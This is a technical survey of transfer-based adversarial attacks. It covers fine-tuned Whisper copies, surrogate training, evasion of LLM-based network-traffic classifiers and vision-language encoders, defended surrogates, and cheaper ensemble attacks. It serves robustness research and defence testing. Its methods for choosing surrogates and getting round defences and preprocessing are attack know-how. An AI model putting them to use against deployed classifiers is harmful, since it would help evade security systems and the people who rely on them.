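Fine-tuning a model means continuing its training on data for a narrower task. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations often take a public speech recogniser such as Whisper, fine-tune it on their own recordings and keep the result private. An attacker with labelled recordings can fine-tune a public recogniser too, and can make any number of surrogates from a single download.

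Fine-tuned copies share most of the public originals' weaknesses. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public speech recognisers on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic recordings from Common Voice, a public speech collection, with four passes through the data. They then computed adversarial recordings using only the public originals and tested them on the copies. They measured the damage by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Added words can push it above 100%.

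| Average word error rate | Normal recordings | Adversarial recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Public originals | 24.5% | 136.0% |
| Fine-tuned copies | 16.4% | 92.6% |

The averages for the originals combine the separate results for each language and model. The attack adds about 111 points on the originals and 76 on the copies, so roughly two thirds of the effect transfers to models the attacker has never seen. Nafez and colleagues report that the weakness persists even after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

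Fine-tuned copies of a model all begin with the same parameters, so before fine-tuning they give the same outputs and have the same gradients. Brief fine-tuning changes them somewhat, but a perturbation that exploits something the original learned will still tend to mislead all of them. Their losses are then highly correlated, so each added copy raises the effective number of surrogates only slightly. If the correlation between every pair were 0.9 (an invented figure), the formula for that number would give 1.1 for ten copies. The speech experiment measured transfer from an original to its copies, so the conclusion that several copies add little against an unrelated recogniser is an inference from it.

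Face recognition researchers have met the same problem. Some attacks create several surrogates from one pretrained network by varying its parameters. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024) argues that always starting from the pretrained values limits how different these surrogates can become. Its attack starts from more varied parameters and also uses intermediate states from the training that follows.

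A fine-tuned copy is much more useful when the target comes from the same original. The attacker then needs a close match more than a varied pool of surrogates, and the public original may be enough. If the defender has prepared for attacks computed on the original, a fine-tuned copy can get closer to the target. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned a Polish version of Whisper Medium on a mixture of normal recordings and adversarial ones computed on the public model. New adversarial recordings from the public model then gave a word error rate of only 22.4%. An attacker who knew the defence and trained a copy the same way on other data raised the rate to 57.6%. Their fuller defence, TransferBreaker, reduced this to 44.1%, still far above the 12.0% on normal recordings.

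### Training a surrogate from scratch

If no suitable model is public, the attacker has to collect labelled data and train one. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that this dataset can be smaller than the target's. They trained one ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, and attacked with several snapshots saved during training. The average success rate on four targets was 99.9% with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 98.4% with 5,000. It was still 98.4% when none of the 5,000 were in the target's training set, and 98.2% when the images came from ImageNet instead.

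On ImageNet, using half of the 1.2 million training images lowered the average success rate only from 61.2% to 58.9%. The reduced sets contained about 500 labelled images per class for CIFAR-10 and 600 for ImageNet. Collecting that many is feasible for a task with a few classes and freely available pictures, but much harder if an expert has to label every example. Li and colleagues trained their networks for 100 passes through the data on two consumer RTX 3090 graphics cards. A somewhat smaller network also worked, but a very small one made the attack noticeably weaker.

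These results are probably somewhat optimistic. All the attacks were untargeted, and the budget of 16/255 is twice the 8/255 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. The test with data from another source was also mild, because both sources contained ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. A surrogate trained on scans from one type of medical scanner might differ much more from a target trained on scans from another.

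Training more networks can help, depending on the attack. Li and colleagues expanded a CIFAR-10 ensemble from four networks to 40 by using ten of each architecture. The success rate of the plain ensemble attack rose from 91.7% to 98.2%, but that of AdaEA, an attack that adjusts the weight of each surrogate, hardly changed (92.9% and 93.1%).

### A traffic classifier and a surrogate trained on public data

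An attacker can easily train a surrogate for some tasks, such as network-traffic classification. A traffic classifier receives a summary of each connection, called a flow, with features such as the number of bytes sent and the duration, and labels the flow as normal or as a particular type of attack. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Zhenpeng Li (2026) assumes an attacker who trains a surrogate on public labelled flows and never queries the target.

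The main surrogate is XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Its output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and the attacker has to estimate one by raising each feature slightly and recording how the surrogate's loss changes. The attacker then uses this estimate to take steps, as in an attack on images. The attacker may change only the features that the sender of the traffic controls directly, which excludes, for instance, bytes sent by the other side. Depending on the dataset, the attacker can change between 14 and 27 features, out of a total of 25 to 83.

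The targets were LightGBM (another classifier made of decision trees), a small neural network and seven language models that received each flow as a line of text. The table gives the share of correctly classified flows that each type of target misclassified after the attack, averaged over budgets from 1% to 50% of each feature's range.

| Public dataset | Language models | LightGBM | Neural network |
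|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% |

The type of surrogate made little difference on average against the language models. Zhenpeng Li repeated part of the experiment with a neural network and with logistic regression, a linear classifier, as surrogates. Across eight combinations of dataset and language model, success rates averaged 50.1% with XGBoost, 49.6% with the neural network and 50.5% with logistic regression. The best surrogate varied between targets. On one RT-IoT2022 target, XGBoost reached 59.4% and logistic regression 40.4%, while on one NSL-KDD target logistic regression was better by 12 percentage points.

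This does not mean that the surrogates closely resembled the language models. In a further test on RT-IoT2022, changes computed on XGBoost misled the language model LLaMA3-8B in 60.7% of cases, but random changes of the same size to the same features misled it in 45.2%, so most of the success in that test did not depend on a surrogate. When the flow was formatted as JSON, the computed changes were no better than random ones. The similar averages for the three surrogates may partly reflect how easily any change misleads these classifiers.

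The neural-network target better shows the risk of relying on a single surrogate. XGBoost transferred poorly to it on four of the five datasets, which Zhenpeng Li attributes to the difference between trees and neural networks. An attacker could train a neural surrogate as well, with little compute, and use both, but the experiment did not test such an ensemble.

The attack also relied on the surrogate learning from the same part of each dataset as the fine-tuned targets, and on the attacker knowing which features the target used. An operator that trains on its own traffic and calculates other features would remove both advantages. Real traffic also limits the attack because some features, such as packet counts, must be whole numbers. On NSL-KDD, rounding the altered features to whole numbers lowered the success rate by 3.6% at a budget of 5% and by 22% to 26% at budgets of 15% or more. The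 study did not check whether the altered traffic could still carry out its original attack.

### Which tasks have a public pool

Tasks can be roughly compared by how many models and datasets researchers have gathered for each. These counts are lower limits on what is public, since none of the studies tried to count everything available.

| Task | Public models in one study | Public data in the same study |
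|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 102, of which 21 defended (Fenaux and colleagues) | About 1.28 million labelled training images |
| CIFAR-10 classification | 88, of which 71 defended (Fenaux and colleagues) | 60,000 labelled images |
| CLIP-type image encoding | 64 surrogates and 9 targets (Huang and colleagues) | ImageNet pictures for computing the perturbation |
| Speech recognition | 4 originals (Nafez and colleagues) | Common Voice recordings in three languages |
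| Network-traffic classification | None used as surrogates; the attacker trains them (Zhenpeng Li) | Five labelled datasets |

An attacker targeting an ImageNet classifier or a CLIP-type encoder has access to more surrogate models than most computers can run at once, so the limits are memory and time rather than the supply of models. Jin and colleagues' remark that several surrogates are "challenging to obtain" is therefore hard to defend for the first three rows.

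The low number for speech recognition partly reflects what researchers choose to test. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) recommends limiting the number of surrogates to reduce computation, not because recognisers are hard to find. It proposes taking surrogates from both main architectures, convolutional networks and transformers, to cover different targets. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) assumes an attacker with a single public surrogate and no access to the target, but this is meant as a hard test for the attack and is not evidence that other surrogates are missing. The more serious limit in speech is probably that the available models are not independent, because many deployed recognisers are derived from a few public ones. This makes the possible surrogates less varied, but it also makes the attacker more likely to have the model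 the target was derived from.

Published work on face recognition also focuses on how much surrogates differ, from which we can infer little about how many independently trained models an attacker could download.

Surrogates are more plausibly scarce in medical imaging and malware detection. Hospitals have to protect patients' scans, and labelling them requires specialists. A security company may keep both its malware samples and its method of turning a program into features private. An attacker may still find public data for a similar task, but its labels and features may not match the target's. If they do match, the attacker can train several architectures on one dataset, which requires more computing power but no more data. Otherwise, all surrogates trained on that dataset will share the same mismatch.

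### What a defender reveals by disclosing a defence

Defenders can make it easier for attackers to choose a surrogate by disclosing details of the target. Fenaux and colleagues studied one small disclosure, whether the target has a defence against adversarial examples, and found that attackers do better when their surrogate matches the target in this respect. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with undefended surrogates added 4.6 percentage points to the error rate of defended targets, while the best attack with a defended surrogate added 17.2 points. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 3.7 and about 8 points.

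The attacker's defended surrogate does not need to be especially robust. Fenaux and colleagues compared ten defended CIFAR-10 models of varying robustness and found no consistent relation between a model's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred. An attacker working on ImageNet might therefore be able to use any of the 21 models from RobustBench.

To measure how much secrecy matters, they treated the choice of models as a game in which the attacker wants a high error rate and the defender wants a low one. The table gives the target's error rate on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM, a refinement of the momentum attack. Without an attack, the error rate is 24.2% for undefended targets and 28.3% for defended ones.

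| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.8% | 36.4% |

A defender who discloses whether the model is defended does best with a defended one. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.4%. A defender who keeps the choice secret can do slightly better by picking an undefended model at random 21.5% of the time. An attacker who always uses a defended surrogate will then sometimes face an undefended target, where the error rate is only 34.8%, while one who switches to undefended surrogates will usually face a defended target and do badly. When both sides choose optimally, the average error rate is 36.1%, about 0.3 points lower than with disclosure.

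Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for nine attacks on both datasets. Disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure left the defender no worse off on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet. They see this as a sign that transparency can conflict with security, but the measured effect is very small, and smaller than the benefit of having a defended surrogate at all.

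Disclosure hurts the defender in this game only because it means revealing which kind of model is in use. The defender could instead publish the policy of using an undefended model 21.5% of the time and keep each individual choice secret. The attacker's best response would still give an error rate of 36.1%, so publishing the policy would not hurt the defender.

Disclosing which public model the target was derived from could do far more harm, although the game does not cover this. Based on the speech results of Nafez and colleagues, an attacker who learns that a private recogniser is a fine-tuned copy of Whisper may need only the original Whisper as a surrogate.

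## What ensemble attacks assume about the target model

Whether the target has a defence is one of several things an attacker would like to know before choosing surrogates. Most published evaluations settle all of them in the attacker's favour. Researchers typically download several ImageNet classifiers, compute adversarial examples on some of them and test the examples on another. This involves five assumptions:

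1. The surrogates and the target learned from the same training images.
2. They choose from the same list of labels.
3. They have similar architectures.
4. They receive the image at the same size and after the same preprocessing.
5. The target has no defence against adversarial examples.

### A taxonomy of attacker knowledge

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers by the knowledge and access they require. Their taxonomy has four dimensions:

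| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Queries before the final example | Not possible; possible |
| Content of the target's answers | Label only; scores for the top few labels; scores for all labels |
| Overlap between the attacker's data and the target's training data | None; partial; complete |
| Amount of data the attacker has | Too little to train a useful model; enough |

An attacker who only downloads a model has no data, but benefits from the data used to train it. Suya and colleagues therefore classify such an attack by how much that data overlaps with the target's training data. Overlap refers to the kinds of images and labels, not to individual files, so two separate samples from the same source overlap completely. Attacking one ImageNet classifier with others also counts as complete overlap, even though the attacker never handles a training image.

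Most research on attacks without queries assumes that the attacker's data completely overlaps with the target's training data. Suya and colleagues found no such attack designed for someone with plenty of data that overlaps only partly with the target's, or not at all. They consider this the most relevant case in practice, because anyone can collect roughly similar pictures from the internet, but few people can sample from a company's private training set. Of the 24 combinations in their taxonomy, 12 had no published attack. *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (2021) assumes the attacker has even less. It describes a "no-box" attacker, who has neither pretrained models nor a large dataset and must train a surrogate on a small number of images.

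The taxonomy covers data and labels, but has no dimension for the target's architecture, preprocessing or defences.

### The same training data

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the report on the 2017 NIPS competition, describes black-box attackers who train their own model on the target's dataset. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, object that an attacker who has that dataset is not in a black-box setting. They reviewed the evaluations of 18 earlier techniques and found that nearly all used surrogates and targets with overlapping training data.

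To remove the overlap, they collected about two million pictures for the ImageNet labels from services such as Flickr and Google. They chose 25 classes, removed irrelevant pictures by hand and trained surrogates on about 1,000 pictures per class. Some surrogates distinguished all 25 classes, others only 14 or 2. They then trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into perturbations, to mislead an ensemble of these surrogates. The targets were a ResNet-50, a VGG-13 and a MobileNet-V2 trained on ImageNet. For comparison, they repeated the attack with ImageNet surrogates, which share the targets' training data and all 1,000 labels. The table gives the targets' average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

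| Surrogates | Collected data, 14 classes | Collected data, 25 classes | Target's data, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Jalwana and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge of the target's data and classes inflates measured transferability. With 25-class surrogates, the inflation is 4 to 14 points. With three two-class surrogates, the drop was 33.6 points, so the gap grew to 24 points. A surrogate that separates few classes can rely on crude features, and a perturbation that destroys those features may leave the target enough information to classify the image.

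The ImageNet surrogates were also trained on far more pictures and classes, so part of their advantage may come from better training rather than from data they shared with the target. On the other hand, the strict setting was less strict than it sounds, because ImageNet's pictures also came from the web and all the attacked pictures belonged to six classes that ImageNet includes. In the taxonomy of Suya and colleagues, this is probably partial overlap with enough data, one of the cases for which they had found no attack.

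For an attacker with few models, the most useful finding is that one more surrogate roughly made up for not having the target's data. Four surrogates trained on collected pictures lowered accuracy by 55 to 61 points, about as much as three surrogates that shared the target's data and labels. This fits the results of Li and colleagues, whose surrogates lost little when trained on pictures from another source.

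Evaluations can also favour the attacker when the attack has been tuned with feedback from the supposedly unknown target. Yongxiang Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) point out in *S4ST* that even researchers who use no training data often choose and tune their attacks this way. Their own method needs only the surrogate. They compute an example while applying one image transformation, such as rescaling, and check whether it still misleads the same surrogate under a different transformation. The attack they tuned with this check had an average targeted success rate of 83.0% at a budget of 16/255, 14.2 points above the previous best method of its type. An attack can therefore do well without feedback from the target, but one tuned with that feedback may do worse against a target its designers never tried.

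### The same list of labels

The target model's list of labels matters little in an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack, if the attacker wants the target model to output "snake" and no surrogate has a snake class, there is no loss $L(f(x'),t)$ to minimise.

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*, get around this by targeting a proxy class. They first build a class correspondence matrix, which records how closely each of the surrogate's classes is related to each of the target model's. To make the target model predict "snake", the attacker might then alter the image so that the surrogate moves towards predicting "lizard".

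They tested the idea on 30 broad classes, each made by merging five ImageNet classes, such as five breeds of hound. They trained the surrogates, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, on 15 of these classes, and trained six target networks on the other 15. In a second test, they split the classes so that the two halves had less in common. Every attack used ten steps and a budget of 16/255, and they attacked only images that the target had classified correctly. The table compares the ordinary momentum attack, which works on the surrogate's output, with an attack on features at four of the surrogate's internal layers.

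| Label wanted from the target | Proxy class on the surrogate | Momentum attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6% | 65% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12% | 56% |
| Spider | Insect | 7% | 44% |
| Weasel family | Monkey | 9% | 24% |
| Fungus | Fruit | 2% | 6% |

The proxy works only with the feature attack, and only if a network represents the two classes similarly. A surrogate's output layer has to separate lizards from the 14 other classes it was trained on, whereas its internal layers probably respond to scales and body shapes that lizards share with snakes. Untargeted success depends much less on the proxy. For ten pairs in the second test, the momentum attack made the targets output a wrong label for 24% to 30% of the pictures, and the feature attack did so for 44% to 61%.

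The same approach also worked when the surrogates and targets were trained for different tasks. With ImageNet classifiers as surrogates and three scene classifiers trained on Places365 as targets, the feature attack's success rate ranged from 7% for "hot spring", using the ImageNet class "geyser", to 81% for "shoe shop", using the ImageNet class of the same name. But a matching name did not guarantee a high success rate. The ImageNet class "barn" produced the scene label "barn" in only 21% of cases, while "mountain tent" produced "campsite" in about 60%.

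To build the matrix for a target whose labels differ from the surrogates', the attacker needs the target's list of labels, which a commercial service may not publish. Suya and colleagues mention that Google's Cloud Vision uses tens of thousands of labels, so an attacker may not know which of several near-synonyms to expect.

### Similar architecture and identical preprocessing

The low transfer from ResNet-50 to vision transformers in the earlier benchmark suggests that architecture matters a great deal, though how much depends on the attack and the budget. Hanrui Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed seven attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on 500 pictures. At 16/255, the plain iterative attack misled the transformer ViT-B in 3.0% of cases and ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network, in 8.8%. OPS, which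 transforms the image while computing the change, misled them in 65.0% and 83.4% of cases at the same budget, but only 8.2% and 21.8% at 4/255.

A surrogate with the same architecture as the target may not help either. When Hanrui Wang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, none of the seven attacks succeeded in more than 2.2% of cases. With the roles reversed, the best attack succeeded in 6.4%, so the difference in training mattered far more than the shared architecture.

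Preprocessing includes everything that happens to a picture before the classifier receives it, such as resizing, compression and filtering. A single unknown step can greatly weaken an attack, as another experiment by Hanrui Wang and colleagues shows. The surrogate and target were the same ResNet-50, and at 4/255 the plain attack misled the target every time without preprocessing. Its success rate fell to 31.4% when the target first smoothed the picture with an averaging filter, and to 19.4% when the target first compressed it as a JPEG at 20% quality. These figures overstate the attack's success, because filtering or compression alone caused errors on 11% to 13% of the unaltered pictures. But 20% quality is harsh, and ordinary compression would probably remove less of the perturbation.

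An attacker with only one surrogate can prepare for such steps by putting a similar step in front of it. Including the averaging filter in the computation raised success against JPEG compression from 19.4% to 35.8%, and against a different smoothing filter from 32.8% to 100%. Resizing may be even easier to prepare for. Yongxiang Liu and colleagues explain that nearly all vision models learn from randomly scaled and cropped pictures, so the models share an ability to recognise objects at different sizes. An attack that rescales the image during the computation exploits this ability. Their experiments suggest that a different input size is a smaller obstacle than an unknown filter, though they do not isolate the effect of input size.

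### An undefended target

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, argue that the success of transfer attacks depends largely on weak targets. They tested 13 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 4/255, first against an ordinary ResNet-50 and then against an adversarially trained one. One of the attacks, BASES, uses an ensemble of ten ordinary surrogates and queries the target to adjust the weight of each. It succeeded 81.1% of the time against the ordinary network and 2.8% against the adversarially trained one. LGV, one of the strongest attacks with a single surrogate, fell from 90.1% to 2.9%. Ten surrogates and feedback from the target therefore gave no advantage over one surrogate when no surrogate had been adversarially trained like the target.

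Djilani and colleagues then computed the attacks on defended surrogates. BASES used a defended WideResNet-101-2 and a defended Swin-B in place of the ten ordinary networks. GHOST, which simulates several models by varying one surrogate, used only the WideResNet-101-2.

| Target | Attack | Ordinary surrogates | Defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | BASES | 81.1% | 17.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | GHOST | 49.4% | 18.0% |
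| Defended Swin-L | BASES | 1.3% | 12.6% |
| Defended Swin-L | GHOST | 0.5% | 8.2% |

Against the defended Swin-L, BASES did about ten times as well with a few defended surrogates as with ten ordinary ones. Part of this gain may come from the Swin-B surrogate, which has nearly the same architecture as the target and comes from the same research group. The GHOST result, which does not have this problem, also shows a large relative gain. Still, the best attack failed on seven out of eight pictures.

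A target can also be partly defended. One system in the study combines a defended network with an ordinary one to keep its accuracy on normal pictures high. It ranks second on RobustBench, which tests defences with white-box attacks, but several transfer attacks succeeded more often against it than against networks with simpler and older defences. Djilani and colleagues suspect that this happened because ordinary surrogates were a good match for the system's ordinary network.

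### Whether defended surrogates also work on ordinary targets

RobustBlack reports that an attacker who chooses defended surrogates loses 35 points on average against an ordinary target. *Defense That Attacks* reports the opposite. Its experiment used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger networks as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, with an attack budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 altered pictures, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

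| | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained surrogate | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Here the adversarially trained surrogate is the better choice against both kinds of target. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) reported a similar result in an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10, where the strongest examples came from the paper's own defended network and worked on both ordinary and defended targets.

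The difference in budget probably explains much of the disagreement. In Hanrui Wang and colleagues' experiments, the plain iterative attack computed on a defended Swin-B at 16/255 misled four ordinary classifiers in 78.5% of cases on average. At 4/255, the same attack computed on a defended ResNet-50 misled an ordinary ResNet-50 in only 5.6% of cases. An adversarially trained network ignores many faint patterns, so an attack on it has to alter visible features of the object. It can alter them enough to confuse almost any classifier if the budget is large, but not if it is small, and it doesn't use the faint patterns that would have misled an ordinary target.

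*Defense That Attacks* also used a form of adversarial training that takes little compute, while RobustBlack used some of the strongest defended models available. Its accuracy figures include mistakes the targets would have made on unaltered images, which adversarial training tends to make more common. The advantage over ordinary surrogates doesn't depend on this, because both rows of the table are for the same targets.

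### Transfer within a family of defences

If a defended surrogate works best on defended targets, defences of the same kind may share weaknesses. Hanrui Wang and colleagues tested this on three families of defences with a perturbation limit of 4/255, always using a single surrogate and a simple iterative attack.

Among four adversarially trained classifiers of different architectures, the transfer attack succeeded in 5.8% of cases on average, with individual results ranging from 1.4% to 13.6%. Attacks computed directly on these targets succeeded in only 30.2% of cases, so the transfer attack succeeded about a fifth as often.

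Among image encoders, transferred attacks came much closer to matching attacks computed on the target itself. The researchers placed three defended versions of CLIP, called FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP, in the vision-language model LLaVA. When the target used SimCLIP, adversarial pictures computed with FARE changed a correct answer into a wrong one in 11.6% of cases, compared with 12.8% for pictures computed with SimCLIP itself. Pictures computed with the ordinary CLIP encoder had no effect when the target used FARE or SimCLIP. Both are fine-tuned from CLIP, which may explain part of their similarity, as with the fine-tuned speech recognisers.

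Purifiers try to remove a perturbation before classification. To attack them, the attacker used a surrogate made up of a fast diffusion-based purifier, DDIM, followed by a ResNet-50. Such purifiers add random noise, so the attacker averaged the gradient over five runs at each of 40 steps, which took 2.3 minutes per picture. The attack succeeded 58% to 96% of the time against eight other purifiers, averaging about 80%. An attack that ignored purification averaged about 16%, counting pictures that were misclassified even when unaltered.

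Hanrui Wang and colleagues infer that if one defence is breached, every defence in its family may be vulnerable. Their purifier experiment used the same ResNet-50 classifier in the surrogate and the target, so it supports only the narrower conclusion that keeping the purifier secret gives little protection once the attacker has the classifier. The researchers reply that a shared classifier does not make transfer inevitable, since an attack computed with the averaging filter succeeded in only 7.4% of cases against DiffPure. This shows that the purifier matters, but it doesn't show how the DDIM attack would perform against a different classifier.

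The choice of purifier still matters to an attacker who can use only one as a surrogate. Attacks using DDIM worked against both simple filters and stronger diffusion-based purifiers, while attacks using simple filters failed against most of the stronger purifiers. A perturbation that survives strong purification usually survives weaker purification too.

### Choosing surrogates by their similarity to the target

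These results would be easier to use if the attacker could measure how similar a surrogate is to the target. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes measuring this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the internal activations of two networks. The method is intended for organisations that want to test their own models before release.

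The tester runs the same $n$ pictures through both networks. For each network, they calculate how similar its activations are for every pair of pictures, which gives an $n \times n$ matrix. After centring the two matrices, $K$ and $M$, so that their rows and columns average zero, they compute

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2}}$$

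The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when pictures that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other, for instance if each network responds similarly to pandas and gibbons but differently to trucks. The networks may have different numbers of neurons, because the formula only compares pictures with each other.

Cox and Bunzel recommend testing with more than two surrogates, preferably at least five. At least one should be very similar to the target and at least one very different, so that they cover more of the possible weaknesses. They suggest rough thresholds for the similarity score of at least 0.55 for similar surrogates and at most 0.35 for different ones. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, so there may be few public models that meet either threshold.

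A defender can compute these similarity scores because they can record the target's activations. An outside attacker sees at most the target's output scores, and in a pure transfer attack doesn't see even those. They can still compute CKA between their own surrogates and discard near-duplicates, but they can't determine from this which surrogate is closest to the target. The sensitivity maps that Hanrui Wang and colleagues use to compare defended classifiers have the same limitation because they require the target's gradients.

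Cox and Bunzel also do not test their proposal experimentally. They rely on earlier work that linked CKA to attack success, and do not show that their selection finds more weaknesses than a random one. CKA is usually computed on unaltered images, on which an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one may behave similarly even though few attacks transfer between them. A defender should therefore include defended surrogates whatever their CKA scores.

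### Which assumptions matter most with a small pool

The studies used different budgets and targets, so their figures do not give an exact ranking. For an attacker with few models, the size of each loss matters less than whether the attacker can make up for it.

Not having the target's training data is one of the easier problems to overcome, at least for ordinary photographs. Jalwana and colleagues found in their experiment that one extra surrogate roughly made up for it. Unknown preprocessing can reduce transfer more, but the attacker can include filters and resizing in the computation, which takes more time but doesn't require more models. For a targeted attack, the label list matters more, because adding surrogates doesn't help unless at least one has a class that resembles the desired label.

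A large pool of surrogates helps most with differences in architecture between the surrogates and the target. Adversarial examples that Yang and colleagues made with 20 convolutional surrogates usually fooled even a vision transformer. An attacker with two or three surrogates has to choose them more carefully or use a stronger attack.

The most damaging mistake is to assume wrongly that the target is undefended. In the scaling study, very large ensembles of ordinary surrogates made some progress against defended networks, but an attacker with few surrogates can't build such an ensemble. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, even ten ordinary surrogates achieved almost nothing against defended targets. Defended surrogates helped against those targets but hurt against ordinary ones. At that limit, an attacker who can run only one or two models has to guess correctly whether the target is defended.

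## Attacks for few models or little memory

An attacker may be unable to run a large ensemble because they have too little memory and time, or too few models. Someone attacking an ImageNet classifier can download more surrogates than one graphics card can process together, but can spread them over the steps of the attack. Someone attacking a specialised task may have only one network, and then has to make variants of it.

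### A different few models at each step

An ordinary ensemble attack uses the same surrogates at every step. Yang and colleagues' Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA) lets them vary between steps. If an attacker has 20 models but can process only four at a time, SEA draws four at random before each step, then takes an ordinary ensemble step using their averaged logits. The accumulated momentum carries over from one selection to the next.

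With a pool of $s$ models, $m$ models per step and $T$ steps, the chance that a given model never comes up is $\left(\frac{s-m}{s}\right)^T$. The expected number of different models in the whole attack is therefore

$$s\left(1-\left(\frac{s-m}{s}\right)^T\right)$$

With four of the 20 models used at each of ten steps, this gives 17.9. The attacker computes 40 gradients, as many as with a fixed set of four, but about 18 models contribute to the result. The table adds SEA to the earlier results for four and for all 20 models. All of these results use the momentum attack with a budget of 16/255 and the same eight targets.

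| Models at each step | Different models over ten steps | Average success rate | Success rate on ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed 4 | 4 | 72.6% | 54.7% |
| A changing 4 | about 18 | 88.4% | 77.3% |
| All 20 | 20 | 93.2% | 85.5% |

Running all 20 models at every step takes five times as much time and memory as running four. The changing selection achieves about three quarters of the gain without the extra time and memory.

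A smaller experiment suggests that the total number of models matters more than how many run at each step. Attacks on four defended targets succeeded in 30.8% of cases with three fixed surrogates, 35.1% with three drawn at a time from a pool of four, and 35.2% with all four run at every step.

The analogy between surrogates and training data suggests why. Each adjustment in network training uses a small random batch instead of the whole training set, and later batches even out the errors. SEA uses surrogates the same way, and with a decay factor of 1.0, its momentum total weights the gradients from all earlier steps equally.

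On this account, the attacker should avoid drawing the same models repeatedly, and the measurements support this. With two models per step, random draws cover about 13 of the 20 models in ten steps, and the attack succeeded in 83.5% of cases. When Yang and colleagues drew models without repeats, the attack covered all 20 and succeeded in 85.5% of cases. A procedure that learned which models to draw did no better than random draws, at 83.0%. With four models per step, the success rate rose quickly as the pool grew from 4 to 20 models and more slowly from 20 to 40.

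SEA helped the momentum attack most. Using a changing set of four models instead of a fixed set raised that attack's success rate by 15.8 points, compared with an average of 8.5 points across the eight attack methods that Yang and colleagues tried. The gain was only 3 points for PGN, a stronger attack that looks for flat regions of the loss, because the fixed set already succeeded in 92.9% of cases.

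The fixed four may also have been a weak choice. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues used one network each from the ResNet, VGG, DenseNet and DPN families. On the six targets that both experiments share, this varied set averaged 71.9%, while the fixed four averaged 66.7% in the main experiment and SEA averaged 85.3%. So an attacker who can't change models during the attack can recover some of the difference, but less than half, by choosing them well.

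### Time and memory

Other researchers have tried to get more out of a small, fixed set of surrogates. AdaEA adjusts each surrogate's weight during the attack according to how much it contributes, and reduces the disagreement between the surrogates' gradients. Yang and colleagues measured how long such attacks took to compute 1,000 adversarial examples with momentum and four models per step. SVRE and CWA, described earlier, also reduce gradient conflict.

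| Attack | Average success rate | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVRE | 79.8% | 36.8 minutes | 15.5 GB |
| AdaEA | 73.8% | 88.7 minutes | 19.1 GB |
| CWA | 73.2% | 9.1 minutes | 20.1 GB |
| SEA | 88.4% | 5.9 minutes | 14.1 GB |

SEA took about a sixth as long as SVRE and a fifteenth as long as AdaEA. The differences in memory are much smaller, as all four attacks process four models at a time. The comparison of success rates is uneven because SEA draws on 20 models and the others use four. The methods can also be combined. With a pool of four models, drawing three at each step instead of keeping the same three raised the success rate of CWA by 6 points and that of SVRE by 4.

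AdaEA looks like a poor use of time, since it takes roughly 16 times as long as the plain attack with four fixed surrogates (about 5.4 minutes) and gains 1.2 points. Li and colleagues found the same small gain with four surrogates on CIFAR-10. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, AdaEA averaged 67.1% and a plain ensemble of the same four networks 66.8%. SVRE (66.2%) and CWA (59.7%) both did worse than the plain ensemble, so these figures hardly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that methods which adjust the weights or regularise the gradients outperform plain averaging.

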